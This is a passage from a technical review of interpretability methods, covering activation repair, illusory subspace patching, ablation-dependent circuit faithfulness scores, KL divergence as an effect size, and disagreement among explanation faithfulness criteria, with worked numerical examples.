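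One proposed repair is to move the edited activation back towards normal ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) trains a diffusion model on a billion activations, so that it learns to turn random noise into realistic activations. After steering, the method mixes the edited activation with an equal proportion of noise, and the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. This is meant to keep the intended concept while correcting features that don't occur in real activations.

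The test covered 500 randomly chosen SAE latents for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At the same level of fluency, the repaired outputs matched the latents' labels better than the unrepaired ones did. Some failures of SAE steering therefore come from unrealistic activations and don't count against the labels. But a repaired test also depends on what the diffusion model changed, so researchers should check that the repair alone doesn't produce the effect. The diffusion model also processes each token position separately, so a repaired activation can be realistic on its own but not fit the rest of the passage.

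### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching part of an activation can produce the right answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ would affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose x is 1, and we patch from a run in which x is 5. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 uses the difference in h₁ between the runs to make h₂ nonzero. This gives h = (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears completely successful, although the direction has no component along h₃, the unit that carries the signal.

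Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to give the name that appears only once. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. Their score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name:

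| What they patched | Whole component | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of one MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the layer's output weights don't pass on. If the direction works as claimed, removing this part shouldn't change its effect. Most of the effect disappeared in the MLP layer but remained in the residual stream, so the check can separate a doubtful direction from a good one.

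Researchers disagree about how often such illusions occur. Even in the toy network, whether a direction counts as illusory depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this but argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

A trained direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along a unit direction d has the effect

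(d·w)(d·Δ)

and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch, w·Δ. With Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has −0.21. The larger number comes from leaving out a part that pushes the output back, and it doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept better.

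On the benchmark CausalGym, the median score of DAS was two to three times that of patching the whole activation, which is a good control because it involves no training. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Causal effect can therefore mislead in the same way as a fidelity loss once a tool is trained on it.

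A repair that only makes edited activations more typical may not remove false successes that depend on hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", the edited activations in these false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than those in genuine successes, by two common measures of distance.

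Liu and Chen's detector limits the activations of later neurons to their usual ranges and checks how much of the effect remains. It works well when a pathway drives single neurons outside those ranges, but is unreliable when only the combination of activations is unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, it flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task when DAS could not use the directions that normally carry the information. The flagged cases are only candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

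### KL divergence as an effect size

Many causal tests report the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output after an edit, as Gurnee and colleagues did for ablated lens directions. Tests of spliced-in reconstructions use the same formula for a different purpose. A reconstruction is meant to replace the activation without changing anything, so a low divergence is good, and an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score. An ablation is meant to remove something the model uses, so a divergence near zero means that the removed part didn't matter there.

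An edit in a causal test can produce a high KL divergence without changing the output as predicted. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.90, and "blue" and a comma 0.05 each. One edit lowers "red" to 0.10 and raises "blue" to 0.85. Another also lowers "red" to 0.10 but raises the comma to 0.85. Both edits produce a divergence of 1.84 nats, but only the first fits the prediction that the planet has changed from Mars to Neptune. KL divergence is most useful when it is compared with the divergence from a random edit of equal size and reported with a measure of the predicted answer.

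### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

A circuit is the set of a model's components that supposedly performs some task. Researchers want the model's output to change when they ablate the circuit and to stay the same when they ablate everything else. In the second case, a KL divergence from the full model is again a fidelity loss.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores depend heavily on how researchers do the ablation. They re-examined a well-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, whose discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Other reasonable ablation choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score depended on whether researchers ablated components or the connections between them, whether they substituted mean activations or activations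 from another prompt, and whether they ablated every token position.

The score also depended on whether preferences were averaged across prompts before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both, averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Averaging first can also hide large failures on single prompts if other prompts balance them out.

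Some of these differences arise because the ablations test different claims. In a small model built to follow a known program, one connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing. So the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced this way. Earlier researchers concluded that three automatic methods failed to find the correct circuit in this model. All three found it perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it.

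### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Criteria for judging explanations can disagree even when measured correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that select or weight parts of a model's input. Sufficiency tests whether the selected words alone support the prediction, comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction weakens without them, and infidelity tests whether the weights predict how the score changes when the input changes. The paper shows that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

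Suppose a model gives a film review containing "truly", "superb" and "excellent" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and two explanations each select one word:

| Selected word | Probability with only this word | Probability without this word |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| "truly" | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Sufficiency favours "superb", which nearly supports the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness favours "truly", because "excellent" can make up for the loss of "superb".

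Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in a common form that specifies which inputs to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. They conclude that the criteria differ because they test different claims, and that people should choose among them based on what the explanation is for. Their analysis doesn't cover tools that read activations, but the same choice arises with those tools. If a model stores a concept in two places, removing one latent may change little even though that latent alone could support the answer. A researcher looking for every place the model stores the concept would want to find that latent, but it wouldn't suit someone who wants to remove the concept by editing a single latent.
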